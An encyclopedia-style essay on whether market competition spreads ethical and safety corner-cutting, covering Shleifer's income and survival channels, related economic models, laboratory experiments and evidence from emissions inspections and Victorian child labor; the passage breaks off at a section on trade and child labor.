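# Competitive pressure to cut ethical and safety corners

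## Why competition can spread conduct that most firms think wrong

Competition between firms tends to spread corner-cutting, even among owners who disapprove of it. Corner-cutting means lowering costs by dropping a safeguard or breaking an ethical or legal norm, with harm that falls largely on others. A safeguard is any costly practice that prevents harm, such as maintenance, inspection, rest hours for drivers, employing adults rather than children, or human review of decisions. The subject comes up in debates about factories, transport safety, bribery and, more recently, companies that develop AI.

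If competition causes such conduct, replacing the owners will not end it, because better owners will face the same prices and many of them will end up doing the same things. People usually blame greed instead, which would make better owners the solution.

### Shleifer's argument

The Harvard economist Andrei Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, argued that competition, as opposed to greed, plays the crucial part in spreading much of the conduct that people condemn. His five examples are child labor, corruption, very high executive pay, manipulation of reported earnings, and commercial activities by universities. In the first four the practice lowers costs (high pay and flattering accounts do so by propping up the share price, which makes capital cheaper). For universities it raises revenue. The argument runs as follows:

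1. The owner of a firm values ethical conduct and will give up some profit for it.
2. Ethical conduct is a normal good, the economists' term for something people buy more of when their income rises and less of when it falls.
3. Rivals adopt a condemned practice that lowers their costs, and they cut their prices.
4. The market price falls, and the owner's income falls with it.
5. With less income, the owner buys less ethical conduct, which in practice means adopting what the rivals do.

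Nobody's values get worse in this chain. The owner acts differently at step 5 than at step 1 because their income has fallen. Each firm that gives way also adds to the price pressure on those that have not.

Competition can spread unethical conduct through two channels, both of which Shleifer mentions when he discusses child labor. Through the survival channel, firms that keep a costly safeguard make losses and leave the market, whatever their owners want. Once one firm hires children and lowers its price, for example, its competitors must hire children too or go out of business. Through the income channel, which is less extreme, competitors can refuse and stay in business, but their rivals' lower prices reduce the owners' profits and so their willingness to pay for ethical conduct.

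The distinction affects what evidence to look for and which policies can work. Under the income channel, the same firms stay in the market and change their behavior, so persuading owners to care more can help. Under the survival channel, scrupulous firms close and other firms take their customers, so persuasion mostly affects which firms go bankrupt.

Shleifer's claim is about why condemned conduct spreads, and it can be true even where the condemnation is mistaken. He takes no position on whether each practice he discusses does harm on balance. For some poor families the alternative to child labor is malnutrition, and a bribe may get a small business past an unreasonable regulation.

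### The debt to Becker

Shleifer calls his analysis closely related to Gary Becker's 1957 book *The Economics of Discrimination*. Becker later summarized the theory in the encyclopedia article *Discrimination, Economic*, where he treats prejudice as a taste that people pay to satisfy. An employer who refuses to hire members of some group gives up income, and the amount measures how strong the prejudice is. According to course material from the Open University, employers without the prejudice have lower costs, so they enter the market, push prices down and eventually force the discriminating firms out, unless something blocks entry.

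Shleifer applies Becker's reasoning to a different preference. His owner pays to avoid hiring children, whereas Becker's pays to avoid hiring members of a minority. Competition makes both preferences harder to afford because only their cost matters, so the same process looks like moral progress in Becker's case and moral decline in Shleifer's.

Becker noted that some nineteenth-century advocates of competitive markets expected them to eliminate most discrimination, and that this had not happened. Competition often weakened the effects of prejudice without removing them. If prejudice can survive decades of competition, conscience presumably can too, at least in part. Becker also observed that market participants in several countries had successfully asked their governments for protection from the "unfair" competition of minorities. People whose preferences cost them money have a reason to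 want the state to impose those preferences on their rivals. This is also true of owners with scruples, and it is one reason a firm might welcome regulation of its own industry.

### A worked example

A hypothetical example makes the two channels easier to tell apart. Suppose a product sells for 108 a unit and costs 100 to make, including 5 for a safeguard. A firm that keeps the safeguard earns 8 a unit. Without it, the firm could earn 13, so the safeguard costs the owner 38% of the possible profit.

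Now all the rivals drop the safeguard and pass the whole saving on to buyers, so the price falls to 103. The firm that still pays for the safeguard earns 3 and could earn 8 by dropping it. The safeguard still costs 5, but that is now 63% of what the owner could make. The firm remains profitable, so the owner still has a choice and only the income channel is at work.

Suppose instead that the market had little rent, so the price started at 103. Rent is profit above what a firm needs to stay in business, and the firm can spend it on ethical conduct. When the rivals drop the safeguard, the price falls to 98 and the honest firm loses 2 on every unit. Its owner can keep the safeguard only while savings or loans cover the losses.

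| Market price | Margin with the safeguard | Margin without it | Share of possible margin that the safeguard takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 8 | 13 | 38% |
| 103 | 3 | 8 | 63% |
| 98 | −2 | 3 | More than all of it |

The example assumes the price falls by the full 5. Where competition is weaker, rivals keep part of the saving and the price falls by less. A firm with loyal customers may also be able to charge more than its rivals for a while.

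### Penalties

So far the firms that cut corners have risked nothing. Suppose an inspector catches them some of the time. For an owner with no scruples, cutting pays when

saving > probability of detection × penalty.

If dropping a safeguard saves 5 a unit and the chance of detection is 2%, the penalty must reach 250 a unit, more than twice the product's price, before dropping it stops being profitable. For a firm that sells 10,000 units, that means a penalty of 2.5 million to offset a saving of 50,000. If the chance of detection rises to 10%, a penalty of 50 a unit is enough.

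Economists usually model crime by comparing the gain from breaking a rule with the expected penalty. Basu, McGavock and Zhang (2013), in *When Competition Corrupts*, trace this approach to a 1968 article by Becker and point out that it is entirely amoral, since the people in it consider only money. If an owner dislikes breaking the rule, that dislike can be added to the expected penalty, so a smaller penalty is enough to deter them. But competition selects for owners whose dislike is weak.

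Thin margins also limit how well fines deter. A firm that earns 3 a unit cannot pay a penalty of 250 a unit out of profit, and will go bankrupt before paying it in full. The most the firm can lose is what it owns, so raising the fine above that amount adds no deterrence unless managers are personally liable.

### What the argument needs

Shleifer's mechanism does not apply to every kind of wrongdoing. It needs at least four conditions:

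- **The practice saves money.** Bribes that reduce a firm's tax bill meet this condition, and bribes paid on top of an official price do not.
- **Buyers do not see the practice, or do not care.** If enough of them will pay 5 more for a product made with the safeguard, the honest firm can charge 108 while its rivals charge 103. Shleifer thinks this rare in the short run, when "people want cheaper shoes" and most do not care who makes them.
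- **Rivals can copy it.** A saving that only one firm can achieve makes that firm richer and may not move the market price very far.
- **Expected penalties are small** compared with the saving.

The income channel also requires owners to treat ethics as a normal good, which is the most contested step. Thanassoulis (2023), in *Competition and Misconduct*, calls the claim that wealthier people are more ethical "debatable", and experiments on consumers have had conflicting results. In Jana Friedrichsen's laboratory study *Is Socially Responsible Production a Normal Good?*, whose abstract appears in Club Troppo's *Who buys social responsibility* (2017), rich participants were significantly less likely than poor ones to choose the more responsible product when a cheaper one was available. Bartling, Valero and Weber (2026), in *The causal effect of income on market social responsibility*, varied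 consumers' incomes in three experiments. Higher income led people to buy more responsible products in all three, and raised the share of such products in total consumption at least slightly.

The later study draws on more experiments and gives Shleifer's premise some support. But the effect on the share looks small, and both studies concern shoppers. An owner deciding whether to keep a safeguard faces a different choice, with a livelihood at stake. It would be unwise to rely much on the income channel alone, but the survival channel does not depend on Shleifer's premise.

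### "If I don't, a rival will"

Owners who cut corners often say that refusing would change nothing, because someone else would make the sale. In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) identify three premises behind this excuse. The first is that suppliers have moral concerns but would lose market share by acting on them. The second is that suppliers care about consequences, so it matters to them whether the harm would have happened anyway. The third is that buyers gain from the misconduct, as a dictator gains from a willing arms dealer.

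The third premise often does not hold. A shopper gains nothing from child labor itself, only from the lower price. The model therefore allows for buyers who favor ethical suppliers, those who are indifferent, and those who buy more when a supplier misbehaves, because they benefit from the misconduct, give in to a harmful temptation, or fail to see through a deception.

Its main result goes against the common view. Under certain conditions the intensity of competition makes no difference to how ethically a supplier behaves. The supplier picks the level of ethics, *a*, at which

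α W′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a).

The left side contains W′(a), the extra social good per unit sold from a slightly more ethical choice, and α, the weight the supplier gives to social good relative to profit. The right side contains c′(a), the extra cost per unit of that choice, and φ′(a), the amount per unit by which it makes the product less attractive to buyers, which is negative if buyers like ethical products. Stronger competition works by changing the demand curve, which does not appear on either side.

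Intuitively, competition has two effects that cancel out. It makes scruples costlier, because a firm whose scruples make it less attractive to customers loses more of them than before. But it also shrinks the profit on each customer, so the firm gains less by misbehaving. The two effects cancel exactly if prices can move freely, the cost of better conduct rises in proportion to output, and firms weigh harm in proportion to the quantity they sell.

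Shleifer reaches a different answer because his model lets an owner's income affect how much they will give up to behave ethically. Dewatripont and Tirole rule this out by assuming that the supplier's satisfaction is profit plus a weighted measure of social good, so a dollar is worth the same to a poor owner as to a rich one. In the worked example, suppose their owner values the prevented harm at 6 a unit. The safeguard costs 5, so the owner keeps it when the price falls from 108 to 103, whatever share of the margin it takes. Shleifer's owner might value the prevented harm at 6 in good times but only 4 after the price falls, and would then drop the safeguard. Which model better describes real owners is an empirical question that the experiments on shoppers do not settle.

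At a price of 98, even the steadfast owner is in trouble. The owner still thinks the safeguard is worth keeping, but the firm loses money and nobody will finance the losses. This is one of the cases in which Dewatripont and Tirole find that competition erodes ethics. When suppliers must break even and buyers' demand rises with misconduct, increasingly intense competition pushes every firm toward the standard of the least scrupulous for-profit supplier, which they call a race to the ethical bottom. If competition is intense, a single for-profit firm entering a market of only non-profits can start such a race. Even then, the moral preferences of workers and investors have some effect, for instance because some people accept lower pay at a firm they respect.

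Standards also erode where prices are fixed, for example by a regulator or a franchisor. Firms that cannot compete on price compete in other ways, including through misconduct if buyers gain from it. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* reported this pattern in vehicle emissions testing, where facilities with more competitors passed more cars. Where buyers favor ethical suppliers, more competition improves conduct instead.

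In this model, when prices are fixed and buyers gain from misconduct, a higher price makes behavior worse, because each extra customer brings in more profit and the firm has more reason to misbehave to win one. This complicates Shleifer's argument, which treats rent as money that an owner can spend on ethics. Rent can equally tempt the owner to misbehave, and a high profit margin alone is not enough to tell which effect is stronger.

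### The number of firms

Basu and colleagues concentrate on survival. In their model the law requires each firm to pay a fixed cost, L, for environmental safeguards before it starts operating, and a firm can avoid the cost by paying a small bribe. There are two kinds of entrepreneur: honest ones who never bribe, and corrupt ones who bribe whenever it pays. The firms sell the same product and choose how much to produce. As more firms share the market, each sells less at a lower price, and an honest firm's profit reaches zero when the number of firms is

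n* = (a − c)/√(Lb) − 1.

Here *a* is the price at which nobody buys, *c* is the cost of making one more unit, and *b* is the rate at which the price falls as total output grows. If *a* − *c* is 100, *b* is 1 and a safeguard costs 25, the threshold is 19 firms. If the safeguard costs 100, the threshold falls to 9. Beyond the threshold, only corrupt firms remain. With free entry, the market will reach that state if there are enough corrupt entrepreneurs to fill it.

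Basu and colleagues find the same sudden change when they let aversion to bribery vary by degrees, from none to absolute, instead of dividing people into honest and corrupt. Below the threshold, the people who pay bribes are those who mind bribery less than they mind the cost of the safeguard. Above it, an honest firm cannot cover its costs, so only people willing to bribe enter. A small increase in competition can thus take an industry from some corruption to universal corruption without any change in people's morals.

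Basu and colleagues connect this with India's ration shops, which receive cheap grain from the government to sell to poor households. Selling it honestly earns so little that running a shop is hardly worthwhile, and many shopkeepers illegally sell the grain at the market price. The case fits the model, although profits there are low because of the official margins, not necessarily because there are many competitors. The model leaves out punishment. Basu and colleagues say that honest police, penalties that make bribes unattractive to officials, or strong social norms could keep corruption negligible even in competitive industries.

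Thanassoulis reaches a more favorable view of markets with many small firms, at least in some circumstances. He notes that misconduct occurs both in markets with many firms and in markets with few. More than 6,600 firms were active in the British market in which sellers missold payment protection insurance on loans, while between 7 and 18 banks set LIBOR, the interest rate involved in another scandal. In his model, firms set prices and then privately decide how much misconduct to engage in. A regulator may then catch them and confiscate part of their profit.

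The result depends first on how firms respond when a new competitor enters. In a mass market, they cut prices to win customers back. Margins shrink, so a firm that gets caught has less profit to lose, and beyond a certain number of firms, misconduct grows with each new entrant. In a niche market, firms give up on the customers who have left and charge more to those who value the product highly. Margins rise, so firms have more to lose, and misconduct declines until it disappears. Thanassoulis gives credit cards as an example of a market where margins have stayed high despite hundreds of competing issuers.

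The effect of competition also depends on the kind of misconduct. Some misconduct provokes an immediate emotional aversion in the manager, which is equally strong however many customers suffer. A small firm makes too little from such misconduct to outweigh this aversion, so a market with many small firms stays free of it, even if it is a mass market. Thanassoulis conjectures that money laundering is of this kind, while misselling is of a less emotional kind that people reason about case by case.

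This protection depends on the model's assumptions. In the main version all managers have the same morals, so it does not show what happens when someone without the aversion enters. Basu and colleagues assume a supply of such people, and in their model the honest firms disappear. The main version of Thanassoulis's model also assumes that a small firm is as easy to catch as a large one. He finds that if small firms are harder to catch, the danger in mass markets grows and the protection in niche markets weakens. Buyers can also prevent misconduct in his model. Where it does great harm and enough customers anticipate it, they distrust low prices and the market stays free of misconduct.

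### Remedies and the long run

Shleifer considers three remedies, in order of increasing coercion.

He is not convinced that long-run market pressure will prevent such conduct. Consumers may eventually turn against shoes made by children, but a subcontractor who refuses to hire children will not stay in business long enough to benefit.

Persuasion, protest and boycotts work better where competition is weak. Nike's brand earns it higher profits than a fully competitive market would allow, so protesters can push it to keep children out of its suppliers' factories. Similarly, the wealthiest universities can afford to turn down some commercial work. Firms without such extra profits cannot respond in the same way, even when their managers agree with the protesters.

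Regulation comes closest to addressing the cause. A common rule is a law or binding agreement that imposes the same safeguard on all rivals, so every firm can pay the 5 without losing its market to a cheaper competitor. In the worked example, the price would stay at 108, or at 103 in the poorer market. But the rule must be enforced against firms that each gain by breaking it, and Shleifer expects governments to fail at this in many cases, especially where the state is weak.

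He nevertheless concludes that competition is likely to be good for ethical behavior in the long run, because it drives innovation and growth. As societies grow richer, people become willing to pay more for ethical conduct, both in what they buy and through government enforcement. Citing the economist Benjamin Friedman, he adds that their moral views also change, with norms of cooperation and inclusion replacing narrow tribal loyalties.

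Shleifer offers this as a belief and presents no data for it. The conclusion holds only if incomes rise and enforcement follows, and neither happens automatically.

The first difficulty is that growth may not raise the incomes of firm owners. An owner in a crowded market may earn thin margins in a rich country just as in a poor one, so growth cannot be counted on to reverse the income channel where it operates, and the improvement has to come from buyers and voters. Richer buyers may choose somewhat more responsible products, but they also buy more of everything, and Bartling and colleagues found that the increase in total consumption can raise total harm. Buyers also need to know which products are responsible, which wealth alone does not ensure.

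The second difficulty is enforcement. Shleifer's pessimism about regulation and his optimism about growth are consistent only if richer states become much better at catching offenders. Many can afford to, but their legislatures still have to fund the inspectors, and when goods cross borders, the rich buyers and the weak inspectorate may be in different countries. If detection stays at 2%, the necessary penalty stays at 250 a unit however much the economy grows. At a price of 98, the honest firm loses 2 a unit until its rivals also have to pay for the safeguard.

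## Experiments and inspection records that isolate the effect of competition

If competition causes corner-cutting, conduct should get worse when competition increases and nothing else changes. In the history of an industry, other things rarely stay the same. When a government opens a market to new firms, prices and owners change, and over the following years companies replace their equipment and legislatures hire or dismiss inspectors. Any of these changes could cause a rise in accidents. Accidents could also fall even if competition caused some, because better equipment prevented more.

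Comparing competitive industries with sheltered ones does not isolate the effect of competition. Chen (2016), in *Markets, Morality, and Economic Growth*, points out that people's values can shape how an economy is organized as well as be shaped by it, and that people with particular traits may choose competitive work. If a competitive industry has many ruthless owners, they may have been ruthless before they entered it.

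To isolate the effect of competition, experimenters randomly assign people to competitive and non-competitive conditions, so that the two groups otherwise differ only by chance. Outside the laboratory, researchers compare many similar businesses that face the same law but different numbers of rivals.

### Mice and money

The best-known experiment is in *Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013). Participants chose between money and the life of a mouse. The mice were real surplus animals that laboratories would otherwise have killed, and the experimenters bought and cared for those that participants saved. According to the translated instructions in Econlib's *Of Mice and Men* (2013), each mouse was young and healthy, with a life expectancy of about two years. Before deciding, participants watched a video of mice being killed with gas.

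Falk and Szech offered participants in the individual condition 10 euros to let a mouse die. In the market condition, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split 20 euros, and the mouse died if they agreed. They found that 46% of the individuals took the money, while 72% of the sellers accepted 10 euros or less. In a larger market with several buyers and sellers, the price of a mouse's life fell sharply. Falk and Szech found no comparable gap for goods without moral significance, and concluded that markets tend to lower moral values.

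The gap between 46% and 72% is weak evidence about competition, because each seller in that market faced one buyer and had no rivals. Sellers in the larger market did have rivals, but the falling price there is hard to interpret, because the sellers who care least about mice will accept the lowest prices. Competition can therefore push the price down without changing how much anyone values a mouse.

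The two conditions also differed in ways that have little to do with markets, and *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) lists several. The individuals decided alone with 10 euros at stake, while the traders had 20 euros at stake and their choices affected a second person's earnings. Most importantly, the individuals decided once and the traders played ten rounds. Falk and Szech classified each seller by the lowest price the seller would accept in any round, so sellers had ten chances to accept a low price.

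Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir ran a new experiment in Zurich to separate these explanations. Participants could take up to 20 Swiss francs, but if they did, the experimenters withheld a 60-franc donation for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. Some participants decided individually and others bargained in a market. Within each group, some played once and others ten times. The table shows the share who would give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

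| | One round | Ten rounds, lowest price | Ten rounds, median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual decision | 41% | 69% | 57% |
| Market | 42% | 75% | 57% |

Comparing one individual decision with ten rounds of trading reproduces the original gap, but the market makes no statistically significant difference when the number of rounds is the same.

Repetition affects the price people accept, and the median price also shows this, so the effect isn't only a product of the scoring. About 60% of the participants who made ten individual decisions changed their price at least once. Judged by their most generous round, 42% of these participants would accept 10 francs or less, about the same share as among people who decided once. Judged by their least generous round, 89% would. The researchers suggest moral licensing, in which good behavior on one occasion makes people feel entitled to a lapse on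 another. A manager who decides every week whether to postpone an inspection also has many chances to give in, whether or not the firm has rivals.

### Paying to avoid harm

Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, built a laboratory market where participants could trade a harmless product at a higher price, as a scrupulous firm's customers can. The two experiments above lacked this option. Producing cheaply harmed a third party, and a more expensive method reduced the harm. The setting resembles Shleifer's because a seller can save money by choosing the more harmful method.

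In their first study, in Switzerland, many buyers and sellers kept choosing the responsible product, and it sold for more than the harmful one. In an earlier version of the work, Bartling and Weber (2013) reported that this behavior generally persisted when they increased competition among sellers or limited what buyers knew. FORRT, a network that promotes reproducible research, lists one successful replication, from 2019, in its replication database. According to that entry, people's willingness to avoid harm depended only slightly on whether the harm fell on a few people or was spread over many.

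More competition therefore does not always drive out a costly safeguard. Shleifer's mechanism works only when buyers do not see the harm or do not care about it, and in this market enough buyers cared to support a higher price. Laboratory shoppers may care more than usual because they know researchers are watching and they spend only small sums.

In *Market Design and Moral Behavior* (2015), Kirchler, Huber and colleagues tested ways of improving conduct among 739 subjects who could keep money or give it to UNICEF for measles vaccines. Some subjects decided alone, and others traded in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both make offers. The threat of a fine improved behavior in both settings, while getting subjects more involved with the vaccines had no effect in either. Making subjects identifiable had different effects in the two settings, which the researchers attribute to different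 perceptions of responsibility. Because fines still worked on people who were trading, the study gives some support to common rules backed by penalties.

Chen randomly assigned data-entry workers to earn either a fixed piece rate or pay that depended on their rank against other workers. They then answered a version of the trolley problem, which asks whether it is right to kill one person to save five. Overall, competition made workers less willing to accept the killing, but in rich countries it made them more willing. Philosophers disagree about which answer is right, so the results are weak evidence about corner-cutting, though they do count against the idea that competition simply makes people less moral.

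### Forty-five tests of one question

These studies might reach different conclusions because they use different tasks. *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) measures how much the design matters. The organizers invited research teams to design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behavior, with one competitive condition and one control condition. The teams had to use real money and could not deceive participants. Of the 95 teams that submitted designs, the organizers picked 50 at random, and 45 delivered working software. In January 2022 the organizers randomly allocated participants to the designs, and 18,123 people completed the experiments, about 400 per design.

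The teams interpreted the question very differently. In one design, participants solved puzzles and reported their own scores, earning £0.10 for each correct answer. The competitive condition added a £0.70 bonus for reporting a higher score than a randomly chosen rival, and the team measured how much people exaggerated. In another, the best performer in a group of 25 won £10, and everyone then decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity. A third team awarded symbolic medals for performance and then let participants pay a small amount to raise or lower other people's earnings.

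Across all 45 designs, competition made behavior slightly worse. The pooled effect was −0.085 when the organizers used each team's own method of analysis (95% confidence interval −0.147 to −0.022) and −0.086 when they analyzed every design in the same way (−0.144 to −0.027). These figures are Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect. If behavior in both groups follows a normal curve, an effect of 0.086 means that a random person from the competitive group behaves worse than a random person from the control group about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

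Even this small effect is not very secure. The organizers had set a significance threshold of p < 0.005 in advance. The uniform analysis met it (p = 0.004), but the teams' own analyses did not (p = 0.008). In four designs, competition appeared to change how many people dropped out before finishing, and adjusting for those designs reduced the estimate to between −0.063 and −0.066. The half of the designs that other teams had rated higher for quality showed no clear effect when analyzed separately, although ratings did not predict effect size across the full set.

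The results also varied much more between designs than chance would explain. In the teams' own analyses, eight designs gave at least suggestive evidence that competition worsened behavior, two gave such evidence that it improved behavior, and 35 were inconclusive. Huber and colleagues estimated that, after allowing for chance, the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.169 across designs, about twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a normal curve, competition improves behavior in roughly three out of ten designs.

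We can therefore learn very little about competition in general from a single experiment. Huber and colleagues calculated that one randomly chosen design would produce a result between −0.477 and 0.308 in 95% of cases. Even an unlimited number of participants would narrow that range only to −0.415 to 0.246. Repeating the mouse experiment with ten thousand people would measure the effect in that design precisely, but a different reasonable design could still produce the opposite result.

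Nobody knows what explains most of the variation in results between designs. Huber and colleagues compared designs by the type of conduct they measured, whether the competition offered money, and whether behaving badly helped people win. Together these features explained only 3% to 6% of the variation, though 45 designs are too few to detect modest differences.

The small average effect is evidence against the idea that competing makes people much less moral. It is weaker evidence about Shleifer's argument, which concerns what happens to firms when prices fall. The income channel depends on owners becoming poorer, but in most of the designs competition gave participants a chance to win extra money. In 19 of the 45 designs, bad behavior did not improve anyone's chance of winning. The survival channel works by changing which firms remain in the market, so it can operate even if no individual's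 behavior changes. A short online experiment in which nobody can lose a business does not test this channel. All the participants also competed against strangers online, and Huber and colleagues caution that laboratory or field studies might give different results.

### Emissions tests in New York

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) used inspection records to study how firms behave when their income depends on keeping customers. The firms were private garages and other businesses that New York State licenses to test vehicle emissions. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, so stations could not compete on price, but they could attract drivers by passing cars that should fail.

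Drivers want to pass inspection, and a station that pleases them may keep their repair business. Owners of a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee could expect to spend over $2,200 a year on service and repairs, and garages typically keep about half of such spending as gross margin. Failing a car might bring in some repair work immediately, but the driver can go elsewhere for the retest. Bennett and colleagues found that drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year.

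This misconduct wins customers but does not make the test cheaper to carry out. The study therefore supports a claim related to Shleifer's, that competition spreads misconduct buyers want. It does not show that firms drop safeguards to match a rival's lower price. The result fits the case in Dewatripont and Tirole's model where prices are fixed and buyers gain from misconduct. Auditors who depend on fees from the factories they inspect have a similar incentive.

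The data covered 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. For each station, Bennett and colleagues counted the other stations within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, and found an average of 1.6. Because they could not observe cheating directly, they looked for pass rates higher than a car's make, model, age, mileage and location would predict.

Each additional inspection station nearby raised the pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. This increase is small, but only 7% of cars fail on average. The researchers calculated that one more competitor leads stations to pass about one in every 100 cars that should fail. The effect shrank with each further competitor but continued up to the sixth.

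Stations in busy areas might have had higher pass rates for other reasons, for instance because mechanics learned tricks from their neighbors. Several comparisons make this less likely:

- **Fleet stations.** Of the 11,423 stations, 442 tested only the vehicles of their own organization, such as a city government or a utility, and had no customers to lose. They did not become more lenient when they had more neighbors.
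- **Older cars.** A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the codes in the car's computer shortly before the test. The rules made this easier to get away with in cars built before 2001, and competition increased leniency more for those cars.
- **Luxury cars.** Their owners were less likely to switch stations, and competition had little effect on their pass rates.
- **New stations.** Stations in their first year, which had few regular customers, responded to competition with more leniency than established ones.

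The number of competitors was still not random, since owners choose where to open a station. Habte and Holm (2022), in *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, tried to correct for this using 22.5 million Swedish roadworthiness tests from 2010 to 2015. They used instrumental variables, a method that relies on differences in competition caused by factors that should not otherwise affect whether a car passes. A working-paper version reported that stations in highly competitive markets were more lenient, even though Sweden had designed the market to discourage rule-breaking. The Swedish parliament had expected competition to lower prices while standards remained high, according to the Swedish National Audit Office's *Re-regulation of the vehicle inspection market* (2021).

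Local competition probably accounts for only part of the cheating. Bennett and colleagues cite studies of California, Mexico and New York estimating that 20% to 50% of cars that should fail pass fraudulently. Even several nearby competitors, each accounting for one car in 100, would explain only a fraction of that. The comparison is rough, because those studies examined an older tailpipe test that was easier to manipulate, and a count of stations within two blocks leaves out competitors a short drive away. But a station with no nearby competitors still gains from satisfying a customer, and regulators do not catch every offender. In 2010 the state conducted nearly 7,000 audits, then revoked 66 stations' licenses and suspended 109.

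## Child labor in nineteenth-century Britain and in exporting countries today

In the early 1860s, 26 firms that owned large potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned the British government for a law restricting child labor in their industry. According to *Bill 55 second reading*, Hansard's record of the 1864 Commons debate, they blamed early employment for ignorance, stunted growth, consumption and distorted spines. The owners said they could not end the practice by agreement because only some of them would consent. Marx quoted the petition in *Capital Volume One* as evidence that competition prevented owners from limiting children's hours voluntarily.

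North Staffordshire had about 180 potteries with 30,000 workers, of whom 4,500 were children under 13, according to the local history page *Scriven's Report on Child Labour in the pottery industry in 1840*. Many started at age eight. They turned the potter's wheel or carried newly molded ware into drying stoves, where one doctor measured temperatures of 120 to 148°F. Twelve-year-old J. Murray told investigators that he had worked all night and had not been to bed since the night before last. He earned three shillings and sixpence a week, with no extra pay for night work.

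The passages that Marx quoted do not mention prices, so the link to competition is partly his interpretation, though others at the time shared it. Charles Adderley, an MP whose constituents included many pottery owners, told the Commons that factory law protected "the good manufacturer against the bad". Adult potters also contributed to the long hours. They often hired the boys themselves, and many of these men idled early in the week, then worked late to catch up, keeping the children with them. The owners told the government's investigators that they could not stop this without risking unrest and delayed orders.

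Marx also described a voluntary agreement that broke down. In 1871, when cotton was expensive, mill owners in Blackburn agreed to shorten working hours for a fixed period. The wealthier manufacturers used the lower output to expand their businesses at the expense of the small ones. The small owners then urged their workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised money to support it.

### What happened after the law of 1864

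In 1864 Parliament extended the Factory Acts to potteries and several other trades, limiting working hours and requiring owners to clean and ventilate their workshops. The pottery owners had wanted a ban on work below the age of ten, but Parliament chose the half-time system, under which children could start at eight if they worked about half the day and attended school.

The earthenware trade easily survived the restrictions. According to Marx, owners who had called them impossible adopted new methods within sixteen months, including better stoves that used less fuel. The cost of making earthenware did not rise. Exports in 1865 were worth £138,628 more than the average of the previous three years, but this is weak evidence that the law helped, because the American Civil War had disrupted a major export market during those years.

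The owners' opinion of the law changed too. Hutchins and Harrison, in *A History of Factory Legislation* (1911), cite a manufacturer who wrote in 1867 that nineteen in twenty earthenware makers, himself included, had at first opposed the Act, and that the same proportion would now be unwilling to give it up. That was one man's estimate, and some of the early opposition was to the half-time system rather than to regulation itself.

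If the new methods cost no more, it is unclear why competition had not already spread them. Some potteries in Glasgow and Newcastle had profitably replaced boys with steam power before the Act. One likely reason is that machinery required money up front, while a boy of nine to eleven cost only about two shillings a week. Marx believed that the Factory Acts hastened the decline of small masters, who could not afford the investment. Large firms such as Wedgwood's may therefore have had a commercial reason to support regulation as well as a moral one.

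The law also had to cover small competitors. In Birmingham's metal trades, the government's investigators warned that regulating factories but not workshops would reward the worst employers, because conditions were worse in the workshops. Fustian cutting, a textile trade often done at home, had a similar gap. A factory inspector reported in 1867 that a cutter who employed only his own family could work all night, while one who hired a couple of women had to send them home at six.

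### Pressure on firms and on families

Shleifer describes a second source of pressure toward child labor, besides undercutting between firms. Families compete for food and status, so when some gain an advantage by sending their children to work, others may follow.

Victorian evidence of undercutting is clearer in baking than in pottery. About three-quarters of London's master bakers sold bread below the "full price". Competitors who charged full price told a government inquiry that these bakers survived by adulterating the bread and getting 18 hours' work from their men for 12 hours' wages. The accusers had an interest in damaging their rivals, and the workers were mostly adults, but the mechanism is the same as with child labor.

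Hutchins and Harrison report that the growing use of children in fustian cutting greatly reduced men's wages compared with 1825. Lower wages for fathers gave families a stronger reason to send their children to work, which would have pushed wages down further.

Kaushik Basu and Pham Hoang Van (1998) turned this circle into a model in *The Economics of Child Labor*. It runs as follows:

1. Parents prefer to keep their children out of work and send them only when adult earnings fall below what the family needs.
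2. Employers can substitute children for adults, although a child gets less done.
3. If children work, the supply of labor is large, so the adult wage is low and parents need the children's earnings.
4. If children stay home, labor is scarcer, so the adult wage is higher and parents can manage without those earnings.

The same town can therefore settle into either of two equilibria, in which nobody has a reason to change what they are doing. The table gives hypothetical figures for two towns that differ in how much the wage rises when children leave the labor market. Each town has 100 families, each with one adult and one child, and a child does half as much work as an adult. Parents send the child to work if the adult wage is below 10 a day.

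| Town and situation | Adult wage | Child's wage | Family income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town A, children work | 7 | 3.50 | 10.50 |
| Town A, children stay home | 12 | None | 12 |
| Town B, children work | 7 | 3.50 | 10.50 |
| Town B, a ban keeps children home | 9 | None | 9 |

In Town A, an enforced ban makes families richer. After wages adjust, parents no longer want to send their children to work, so the ban becomes almost unnecessary. A single scrupulous employer could not achieve this, because the other employers would still hire children and the wage would stay near 7. Factory owners have a reason to resist the ban because they pay the higher wages.

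In Town B, the ban makes families poorer. The adult wage rises only to 9, so parents still want their children to work and some will look for ways around the law. A town might resemble Town B if its factories sell at a fixed world price and cannot pay much more without losing orders.

There is good evidence for the first step of the model. In the potteries, better-off workers often refused to let their own children do the harmful jobs, so these jobs often went to children from poorer families and from the areas around coal mines. A modern experiment in Ecuador also supports it. In *Poverty Alleviation and Child Labor*, Edmonds and Schady (2012) studied poor families who received a cash transfer by lottery. The transfer was worth less than a fifth of what a child could typically earn, yet families whose children were in school used it to delay their start at work. Basu and Van also proved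 that a labor market could have two equilibria, but it is harder for a government to establish whether its own does.

### Does trade raise child labor?

The best-known studies suggest that opening a poor country to international trade affects child labor more by changing what families earn than by increasing competition. Exporters would face cheaper rivals abroad and local producers cheaper imports, which might be expected to increase child labor if competition causes it.

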